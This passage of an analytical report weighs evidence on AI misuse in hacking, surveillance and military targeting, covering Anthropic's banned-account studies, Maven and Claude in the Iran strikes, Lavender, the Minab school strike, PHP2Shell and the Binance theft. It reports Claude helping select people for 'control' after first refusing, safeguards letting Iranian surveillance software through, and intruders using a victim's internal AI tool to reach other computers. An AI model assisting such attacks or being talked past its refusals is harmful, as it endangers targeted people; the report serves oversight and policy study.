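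Others doubted the story itself or Anthropic's motives. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, who refused to believe that models would give attackers help that nobody else could get. Tiffany Saade, a Cisco researcher, told CyberScoop it was odd for Chinese spies to choose an American model whose developer was likely to notice them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence.

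Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. He agreed that the operation was not fully autonomous. People had built the framework that directed Claude, and they reviewed its findings before it went further. He said building the framework was the hardest part. He estimated that the same work would have taken about ten people without Claude. This fits Anthropic's percentages, since removing 80 to 90% of the labour from a ten-person job leaves work for one or two people. But both figures are the company's own estimates from the same records, and neither shows how many of the 30 organisations ten people would have broken into without Claude.

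Anthropic's September 2026 report partly answers Beaumont's objection. It includes indicators for several of the hacking campaigns, which defenders can use to search their own systems for signs of the same attackers. Easterly's objection still stands, because the report does not compare the campaigns with similar operations that did not use AI.

### What 832 banned accounts had in common

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and uses a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques to classify what each one did. This gives some indication of how common each kind of misuse is, which case studies cannot show.

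About two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to spread from one machine to others inside a network (lateral movement). Most of the misuse was therefore preparation for an attack, and the Russian spies and the French-speaking activist were unusual in using AI throughout their attacks.

Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier, but accept that better detection may have contributed.

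Better detection could in principle explain the whole rise. Suppose that 100 serious and 100 minor attackers use Claude in each half of the year, and that Anthropic catches 50 of the minor ones each time. If it catches 25 of the serious attackers in the first half and 64 in the second, the serious attackers' share of banned accounts rises from 33% to 56%, even though the attackers have not changed. The study also found a small shift towards techniques that attackers use once they are inside a network. Catching a larger share of the serious attackers would produce this shift too, so it would be good evidence of a real change only if detection had stayed the same.

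Anthropic included only the banned accounts it knew enough about to classify, so the 832 accounts are not a random sample. The score measures how concerning a case is, so a high average does not mean more attacks succeeded.

### Reports from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes attackers who added AI to their existing ways of working instead of building new ones around it. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) adds that attackers typically combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts, and may use several models in one operation. Its cases were mostly scams and covert propaganda.

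People still did much of the work in a Russian propaganda campaign that OpenAI exposed in October 2026. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the campaign's fake research centre hired people in Latin America, who wrote much of what it published and apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. This differs from Anthropic's cases, perhaps because the two companies have different customers, or perhaps only because they look for different things and publish different cases.

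In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had moved beyond using AI to save time and were deploying malware that uses AI to change its behaviour as it runs. In May 2026, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers using AI on an industrial scale. Google also announced that it had found, for the first time, an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google's discovery may have prevented the attack.

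Anthropic found something similar in a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates. One of the group's automated searches of network equipment found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Both findings support the first two steps of the scenario in which attackers exploit flaws before anyone can fix them. Neither company reports the large number of victims expected in that scenario.

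Google's evidence sometimes shows what happened to the target as well as what the attacker typed, which is an advantage over Anthropic's. Some of it comes from Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins for the victims. Microsoft can also observe attacks from the victims' side. In July 2026 it described a method of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic says the Russian spies used this method.

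### How much the reports can prove

A single well-documented case shows that someone has used AI for a particular purpose, but not how often people do so. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, and says they "aren't typical misuse". If the reports described more cases in 2026 than in 2025, that would be very weak evidence that misuse had increased.

Anthropic is also the only judge of how much Claude helped, and it has no comparison group of similar spies or engineers working without AI. It has high confidence that the Iranian units belonged to domestic security, but only low confidence that the operator contacting people in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security.

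The companies have a stake in what they publish. A report that spies and missile builders choose Claude also advertises how capable Claude is. In its September report, Anthropic also accuses seven Chinese competitors of copying Claude's abilities. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that the report came out in a week when AI safety had suddenly become an urgent issue in Congress. OpenAI depends on AI data centres, and its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* exposed accounts, probably run from China, that blamed such data centres for higher electricity prices.

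These interests are a reason to check the claims, but they don't make them false. Anthropic also admits some embarrassing details, including that Claude helped to choose people for "control" after first refusing, and that Anthropic's safeguards let through much of the Iranian surveillance software. A company that only wanted to advertise would probably have left those out, although they also support Anthropic's argument for stricter controls on who can use powerful models.

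Several of the companies' findings match those of outside investigators. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, and traced the account to the surveillance company S2T. The system closely resembled one in a company brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023. All Eyes on Wagner, which tracks the Russian mercenary group, alerted Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic and confirmed who was running it. The security firm Volexity also concluded in October 2025, from its own evidence, that a hacking group with suspected links to China was using language models.

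The outside work mostly confirms who the attackers were and how they operated, but it cannot confirm how much AI helped them, because only the developer has the full record of what they asked and what the model did. Independent researchers could check this if a company let them read, in confidence, the records of a random sample of its banned accounts. They could then judge how many of the requests a search engine or an older program could have handled, and how typical the published cases are.

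### What account bans achieve

Banned customers lose access to the model but keep what they have already built. Lakana 360 runs on the Malian intelligence service's own systems with local models, so banning the consultant ended the consultant's work with Claude but did not affect the platform. The Yemeni group had already built simulation software that does not need Claude. The Chinese air-defence researcher had connected the targeting software to a model on an internal network.

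Some banned customers come back, and others switch to a different model. Anthropic banned the operators of a service that gave virologists covert access to Claude, but the operators regained access within days. Klein told Axios that some people had moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards and bans caused them too much trouble.

Bans still hinder the people who lose access. They need new accounts, and they may have to finish the job with a worse model. Those who go to the trouble of returning presumably find Claude better than the alternatives. If the tests of Kimi K3 are a guide, a ban should hinder a weapons team more than a surveillance office.

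Bans achieve the most when they come early. Anthropic caught the S2T system at the pilot stage and found no sign that anyone had used its later stages against real people. In Mali, Anthropic acted too late to prevent deployment. Companies can also make it harder for banned customers to switch providers by warning each other, as OpenAI did when its tip led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in Kenya. But these warnings cannot stop someone from downloading an open-weight model. Anthropic does not report how many banned customers resume the same work or how much time they lose.

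## Surveillance and targeting systems governments already use

Outsiders learn about government surveillance and targeting systems mostly from contracts, court rulings, leaked files, officials' speeches and journalists' unnamed sources. A contract shows that an agency bought a system, but not that the system works. An official who praises a system in a speech confirms that it exists, but has little reason to dwell on its mistakes. Leaked police files are rarer, and can show what happened to the people a system picked out.

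### Buying records that would otherwise need a warrant

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location records. In June 2026, the Court extended this to shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*, because even a brief location history can reveal a visit to an abortion clinic or a political rally. Both rulings concern records that the government compels a company to produce. According to Just Security, federal agencies maintain that the rulings do not cover purchases, so an agency can buy similar records from a broker who got them from phone apps.

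Most of the evidence about these purchases comes from press reports and disclosures by members of Congress. In 2020 Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly paid for a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and sometimes includes people's browsing history. The Pentagon admits that it buys commercial data, but the scale of its purchases is uncertain.

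There is much less evidence about whether agencies use language models to search this data for everyone who seems to share a political view. Studies have found that models can infer people's politics from text that never mentions politics, but one study of five models found that they overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%. Just Security describes these as risks and does not report a case in which an agency searched purchased data this way.

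The rules leave agencies a lot of freedom. A 2024 policy calls for extra protection of "sensitive" commercial data but lets each agency decide what is sensitive, and it does not specifically list location records. In 2024 the House passed a bill to ban agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never took it up. In June 2026 the Trump administration withdrew President Biden's memorandum on AI in national security. Its replacement requires agencies to respect privacy law but does not specify how.

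### Section 702 after its lapse

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the National Security Agency to collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each one. The programme had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025. The agency also collects the messages of Americans in contact with those targets, and the FBI has run millions of searches for Americans in databases containing this material. The evidence of abuse is unusually strong because it comes from the court that supervises the programme. According to Just Security, the court found that the FBI's violations were "persistent and widespread" and included searches for people arrested at protests.

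On 11 June 2026 the House rejected a three-week extension of the law by 198 votes to 218. All but seven Democrats voted against it, along with 19 Republicans worried about spying on Americans, according to The Washington Times (2026). A dispute over the next acting intelligence director had already wrecked a bipartisan deal. The law then lapsed for the first time since Congress passed it in 2008.

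Collection continued when the law lapsed because the surveillance court had already approved it until March 2027 (EPIC (2026), *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*). Companies still have to hand over messages. Some lawmakers feared that companies would go to court to avoid this, but McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reported that advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail. March is therefore the more important deadline. In November, two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, were trying to renew the law before the new Congress arrives in January, despite objections from privacy advocates (Sledge (2026), *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

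AI could weaken the privacy rules whether or not Congress renews the law. Intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and an analyst who wants the name has to file a request. A model might work out who USP1 is from the rest of the report, and there would be no request on file. Agencies must also delete most unreviewed material after five years unless it has intelligence value, and a model could write thousands of plausible reasons to keep it. Anything the surveillance court has decided about AI remains classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the court has dealt with either problem.

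The same weaknesses are worse under Executive Order 12333, which lets agencies collect communications in bulk overseas. No court supervises that collection at all.

### Immigration enforcement, Xinjiang and searchable video

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a Palantir tool called FALCON-SA to link people's records across government and commercial databases. In April 2025, federal contracting records showed ICE was paying Palantir about $30 million for a newer system, ImmigrationOS. It was meant to help ICE choose whom to deport, track people who left on their own and manage cases from start to finish. The contract is good evidence of what ICE wanted, but it does not show how often the system picks the wrong person or how much it, rather than ICE staff, determines who is chosen.

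ICE already employs officers to arrest the people it lists, so a shortage of police would limit the harm less than at most agencies.

The best evidence of people being detained after a computer flagged them comes from Xinjiang, in western China. Police there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked Chinese government documents about it. One bulletin covered a week in June 2017, when the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them (64%) to "education and training", which meant the internment camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

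Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a copy of the police app that fed the platform and found that it directed officers to investigate people for lawful behaviour, such as using too much electricity or avoiding their front door. Much of this required only simple rules, so the case provides little evidence of what modern AI adds. But it shows that a state with enough police and camps can act on a very long list of people within days, even when the reasons for listing them are poor.

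The evidence from Europe is much thinner. *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Financial Times report on tools that let officers search video by describing what they want to see. Older tools offered a few dozen preset searches, but officers can now search for two men handing each other a bag, or a car that has passed the same spot several times. A European official said their country uses the technology on its cities to "look for behaviour, not objects".

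The report doesn't name the official or the country, so outsiders can't check which law permits the searches or what happens to the people the searches identify. False alarms are likely to be a serious problem because nearly everyone who hands someone a bag is innocent.

### What the Maven Smart System does

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI targeting software. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts deal with more drone video than they could watch, and Palantir now builds it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, reconstructs how it works from public demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a recent book by the journalist Katrina Manson:

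1. The system gathers satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. The command responsible for the Middle East, CENTCOM, fed it 179 data sources in 2024.
2. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target.
3. A person checks the label and selects the target.
4. The software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack it, by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
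5. The user orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

Maven covers nearly the whole kill chain. Staff previously did the same work on eight or nine separate systems and copied information between them by hand, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

The best public measure of what Maven adds comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. An Army corps using it matched the performance of the targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. But in an exercise, it is easier to measure how quickly a team processes targets than how often it would have killed the wrong people, and CSIS reports no error rate.

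James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said in September that the Maven Smart System had over 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

### Claude's role in the strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Washington Post reported that Maven, with Claude built into it, had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance (The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*). The Post's sources were three unnamed people familiar with the system (OODA Loop's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran*).

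The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that makes Maven easier to use, and notes that Maven could already combine data and assess bomb damage before it had any language model. Some later accounts credit Claude itself with suggesting 1,000 targets, probably because they confuse the number of targets struck with the number suggested, and Claude with Maven as a whole.

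Language models could matter a great deal even as an add-on. An unnamed official told Manson that they had made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. A former Maven technology chief told her that the models can read thousands of detections and find patterns over time. If a model draws an officer's attention to one building in a thousand, it has influenced the choice of target, even if no one calls its output a recommendation.

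Officials have confirmed less than this. CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in March that "advanced AI tools" had cut work from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. DefenseScoop reported that he did not identify the tools. Stanley told a Palantir conference that month how Maven had collected data on Iranian positions and generated plans of attack for US units (Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). In September he said that Maven had helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Maven's role is therefore on the record, but accounts of what Claude did depend on unnamed sources and on the fact that Anthropic supplied Maven's language model.

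Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is 342 a day, and 1,000 in a day is one every 86 seconds. We cannot infer from these rates how long anyone spent checking each target, because CENTCOM's staff build a list of thousands of possible targets before a war starts. An officer could have studied a missile base for weeks before it was bombed in the first hour, or a building could have sat on the list for years without anyone rechecking it.

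### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's army has used at least two systems to find targets in Gaza, the Gospel for buildings and Lavender for people. According to Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, both reportedly generate huge lists of targets that a human operator then approves.

The Gospel is the less disputed of the two systems. The Israeli army wrote on its website in November 2023 that the system helped it to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, who led the army until that January, said the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel produced 100 in a day.

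Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him, without giving their names, that:

- Lavender gave people in Gaza a score for how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at its peak marked about 37,000 of them.
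- The army approved its use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90% correct.
- Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.
- For a low-ranking militant, the army allowed strikes expected to kill as many as 15 or 20 civilians.

If the sample's 10% error rate was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked by mistake. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could have approved the entire list in five or six weeks of ordinary shifts. The error rate may later have risen above 10%, because officers said the army sometimes lowered the score a person needed to become a target, which usually adds more people who don't belong on the list.

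The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to check that it met the requirements of international law.

The two sides agree that the system exists but disagree about what it was for. A database that ranks people by their links to known militants might fit either description, depending on whether officers did the independent checks. Similar accounts from six insiders are substantial evidence that many officers skipped them, but not enough to show how common this was across the army.

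In August 2025 The Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and sources said the calls had helped to prepare air strikes. Microsoft investigated, said it had found evidence for parts of the report, and cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services the next month. This confirms that the army collected data on the necessary scale, but not the 10% or 20-second figures. The army has not published the sample check or its approval records, which could settle both.

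### How autonomous the drones in Ukraine are

In Ukraine, attack drones most often use AI for guidance over the last few hundred metres. A pilot flies the drone by video, chooses a target and locks on to it. If jamming then cuts the video link, software keeps the drone on course. The software does not choose the target, so it would not cause a pilot to mistake a bus for a troop carrier.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, gives the most widely cited figures. It reports that guidance of this kind raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs an average of about 1.3 drones per hit instead of almost seven. The figures come from field experience and not a controlled trial, so units may have saved the better drones for easier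 targets or better pilots. The figures are also almost two years old, and both sides change their jamming constantly.

Software that picks its own targets is much less common. Bondar described full autonomy as a goal that Ukraine had not yet reached. The Ukrainian manufacturer Saker told New Scientist in 2023 that its drones were attacking vehicles without human oversight on a small scale, but the company has an interest in making that claim. By March 2026 the usual description was still "semi-autonomous". Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, interviewed a Ukrainian drone developer who thought the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab had exposed a familiar danger of this way of fighting.

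### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

Lawyers have traced several wrongful arrests in the United States to face-recognition software. The best documented is Robert Williams's, because his lawsuit produced the police's own records. In 2019 an examiner used the software to look for matches to a blurry image of a man stealing watches from a Detroit shop. The software ranked an old driving licence photo of Williams ninth among the possible matches, and the examiner chose him.

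A detective then put Williams's photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked him out. Police arrested him outside his home in January 2020, in front of his family, and held him for about 30 hours.

The police would have had no reason to suspect Williams if the software had not listed him. Two people then confirmed the mistaken match, though neither had independent evidence. The line-up tested only whether Williams resembled the man in the video, which was why the software had listed him, so it was not an independent check. Detroit settled in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed that its police would not arrest people based solely on a face-recognition match, or on a line-up that followed directly from one.

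### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Published death tolls range from about 120 children to 175 people.

The school building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door, but a fence separated the two by 2016. Satellite images from 2018 show bright walls and a football pitch. A US analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to the Los Angeles Times (The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*). The school also had its own website, Air Force Times notes. CNN reported in July that military personnel had ignored warnings about old entries in the database, according to Σγούρδου (2026) in HuffPost Greece.

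So the original error was human, but AI may have contributed by proposing the school as a target or by repeating the old entry without flagging it. Officers could also have checked less carefully because they trusted the AI. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target, and investigators examined whether any AI model was to blame.

The investigators' reported findings support the third possibility. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of US press accounts, says they listed overreliance on AI as a cause, along with poor intelligence and outdated images. Some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it. If this account is right, the officers took the absence of a warning as a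 sign that someone or something had checked the information, rather than following a bad recommendation as people did in the automation-bias experiments.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* has a different emphasis. Reviewers would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military without a comparison of old and new satellite images, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for one. The accounts are compatible, because staff who thought Maven was checking for outdated data would have been less likely to ask.

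It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without AI. In 1999, with no AI targeting system involved, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA misidentified the building. The databases meant to prevent such a mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. Defense One argues that Maven makes the problem worse by letting the military choose targets faster than people can verify them. That is plausible, but an out-of-date entry hit on the first day of a war may well have been on the target list long before then, when there was still time to verify it.

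By July, the Pentagon had not released its findings or accepted blame, according to the Associated Press (2026), and it still had not publicly accepted responsibility in September. CENTCOM has tightened its targeting procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence (The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*). Software that compares every old entry with a recent image could have detected the school, but it could also give reviewers another reason not to check the entries themselves.

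If Maven kept a log for this target, it would settle most of the dispute. The log should show who or what first listed the building and when, whether any model scored or ranked it, what the reviewers had on their screens, and whether anyone opened an image taken after 2016. Investigators could then compare it with the logs for a random sample of other targets. If reviewers opened recent images for nearly all of those, the school was an exception. If they rarely did, other entries on the list were probably out of date too.

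## Breach figures, incident inquiries and studies of repression

The Minab inquiry, the leaked police files from Xinjiang and the AI companies' case reports all describe particular events. If AI is already making hacking, repression or war much worse overall, that should also show up in figures that cover thousands of people. Such figures exist for cyberattacks, and social scientists have produced some for surveillance. The public figures on AI-assisted strikes omit the most important detail.

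### Breaches, ransoms and exploited flaws

The US telecoms company Verizon publishes an annual study of data breaches, using cases from police forces, security firms and computer emergency teams. The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). Software flaws were a more common way in than stolen passwords for the first time in the study's 19 years.

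Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives more of the results:

- Ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, featured in 48% of breaches, up from 44% a year earlier.
- Ransom payments kept falling, and 69% of ransomware victims did not pay.
- Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US agency CISA lists as ones attackers are using. The year before, they had fixed 38%.
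- The median time to fix a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43.

Attackers have become faster and defenders slower. Google's threat researchers measure the average time between a supplier's fix and the first known attack on the flaw. That average has fallen from 63 days in 2018 to below zero, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, so the first known attack now comes, on average, before the fix. A few extreme cases can pull the average below zero. If attackers exploited nine flaws five days after the fix and a tenth 115 days before it, the average would be minus seven days, even though customers had five days to install the fix in nine of the ten cases.

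IBM's 2026 study put the average cost of a data breach at about $6 million, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. The study covered 602 organisations, and the largest breach involved about 115,000 records, so the average is of little use for estimating the cost of thefts that affect millions of people.

### Why a rise cannot simply be credited to AI

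Verizon says in its announcement that AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours, and that its data predates the latest frontier models. Six months after that data ended, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's simulated company network. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploited flaws mainly to organisations' failure to keep up with fixes.

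Attackers also began getting faster too early for AI to explain all of it. An earlier analysis by Google's Mandiant put the average time to exploit a flaw at 32 days for 2021 and 2022, so it had already halved before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. AI may have steepened the decline since then.

Breach figures also depend on the number of flaws that need fixing. Suppose a company can install 100 fixes a month and suppliers begin issuing 130. After six months the company is 180 fixes behind, and attackers have more ways in even though they have not improved. AI could increase breaches in this way even if no attacker used it, because researchers now use it to find flaws that suppliers then have to fix.

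A percentage can also rise while the number of attacks stays the same. If flaws cause 30 of 100 breaches and better password security then prevents 20 of the others, flaws account for 30 of 80, or 37.5%.

Flat figures would not prove that AI adds no risk, because defenders use it too. Victims with better backups can refuse to pay a ransom even if the attack was faster and more skilful than before.

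Verizon looked directly at how attackers use AI and found that the median attacker had sought AI help with 15 known techniques, and some with 40 or 50. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes its conclusion that AI is so far mostly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect". This evidence is less independent than it looks, because Guru and colleagues gave Verizon some of the results, drawn from Anthropic's records of banned accounts.

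A better test would compare flaws that AI should make much easier to exploit with flaws where it should help less. For example, models can read the source code of open-source software, but not that of most commercial network equipment. If attacks on open-source flaws sped up after each major model release and attacks on the equipment did not, AI would be the most likely explanation. The comparison will become less useful as models get better at analysing compiled programs without their source code.

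### The PHP flaws

The scenario in which attackers exploit flaws before anyone can fix them had something close to a real test in October 2026, when researchers at OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Calif reported two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) describes the flaws as AI-discovered. The Hacker News explained that because the flaws were in PHP itself, a site could be vulnerable even if its own code was secure.

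- **17 October:** Security researchers saw the first attempts to exploit the flaws, four days before there was a fix, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.
- **20 October:** Details leaked, two days ahead of the planned announcement.
- **21 October:** PHP's developers released fixes, and attempts on a mass scale began soon afterwards.
- **22 October:** The internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked yet, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. Japan's banks had gone offline.
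- **26 October:** Attacks had succeeded, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, the position described in SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

Within days, security firms reported more serious findings. GreyNoise reported at least six successful attacks. Dream found that a suspected Chinese group had broken into 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). The group had identified about 19,000 firewalls on the internet and narrowed them to 240 targets in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. On 22 of the 24 firewalls, it only left itself a way back in. It concentrated on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Palo Alto Networks, which makes the firewalls, confirmed attacks on a small number of customers,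 according to *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026).

By 30 October, no WordPress site was known to have been compromised through the flaws, although they potentially affected 22.6 million internet systems (Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*). The 24 compromised firewalls were about one in a million of those systems but one in ten of the group's 240 targets. The episode therefore looked much more like the scenario about states and skilled criminals than indiscriminate attacks on everyone who used the software.

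AI had some part in the firewall attacks. Dream found that the group had installed Claude Code and used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. It also found that the group had developed its own exploit for these firewalls and was using it within about three days of the fix. But the findings do not show how much of that work the models did, or how long it would have taken the group without them.

Organisations may have prevented mass exploitation by installing the fixes in time, or the flaws may have been hard to exploit. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, called them more complicated to exploit than expected, and dozens of experts said that attackers would usually have to adapt the exploit to each kind of target. The lack of known WordPress victims supports the second explanation, because many servers ran outdated versions of PHP, leaving attackers plenty of unprotected sites to try.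 Some break-ins may also have gone unnoticed. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* notes that spies favour network devices such as routers, which typically lack standard monitoring software.

Irei asked in December whether the security industry had overreacted. The small number of known victims shows that finding a flaw quickly with AI isn't enough to cause widespread damage. It doesn't settle Irei's question, because nobody knew on 21 October how difficult the flaws would be to exploit. Three months earlier, researchers had used an OpenAI model to find and exploit flaws in WordPress, and one of them said that no human could have done it in ten hours without AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT*, a security firm then reported attacks using those flaws, but it was unclear exactly what the firm had seen.

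### The Binance theft

On 29 October hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor (Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Binance published its own account five days later, which Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, summarises:

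1. In June an engineer clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a fake version of a common programming tool. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned what he and his colleagues did.
2. In September someone posing as a recruiter interviewed a second engineer and gave him a test assignment. He ran it on his work computer, and it installed malware.
3. On 20 October the hackers used an internal Binance AI tool, which they reached from his machine, to get into the computers of the first engineer and a third.
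4. They found that the first engineer had permission to install software on Binance's systems.
5. On 29 October they used that permission from the third engineer's computer and emptied several of Binance's wallets.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool was the only new part of the hack. He said of the other steps, "None of it required a model." A theft in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, supports his point. North Korean hackers stole about $620 million from the network behind the game Axie Infinity, reportedly after sending an engineer a fake job offer.

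Hackers can use AI for work that does not require it, and Binance's account does not explain whether these hackers could have reached the other two computers without the AI tool. If an ordinary administration tool would have given them the same access, the AI tool added little to the theft. Binance could answer this by publishing what the hackers asked the tool to do and which permissions it had. The hackers may also have used a model to write the malware or prepare the fake interviews, which Binance's account would not necessarily reveal.

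The case also exposes a gap in the usual threat models. Most cover attackers who use AI, but here the AI belonged to the victim. A company that connects an AI tool to its employees' computers creates a new route between those computers, which an intruder could use without having any AI.

One theft on this scale can also dominate a year's statistics, since $6.3 billion equals the cost of about 1,050 average breaches in IBM's study. Binance said it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. If one of those had also succeeded, the year's losses might have been far higher even though attackers were no more capable.

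### Facial recognition and protest in China

Statistics on repression are harder to obtain because the governments responsible seldom publish them. For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues used public records instead. They took 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database built from news reports, and compared them with almost three million Chinese government purchasing contracts.

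"AI-tocracy" found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI and high-resolution cameras in the three months after unrest in their area. Since officials might have bought the equipment anyway, the paper also looked at unrest linked to the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but should have little direct effect on police purchases. This unrest also led to more buying, which is fairly strong evidence that protest caused some of the purchases.

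It was harder to test whether the technology then reduced protest, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as if facial recognition causes unrest. Beraja and colleagues looked instead at days when the weather would normally bring people onto the streets. On those days, there was less unrest in areas where police had already bought more facial recognition.

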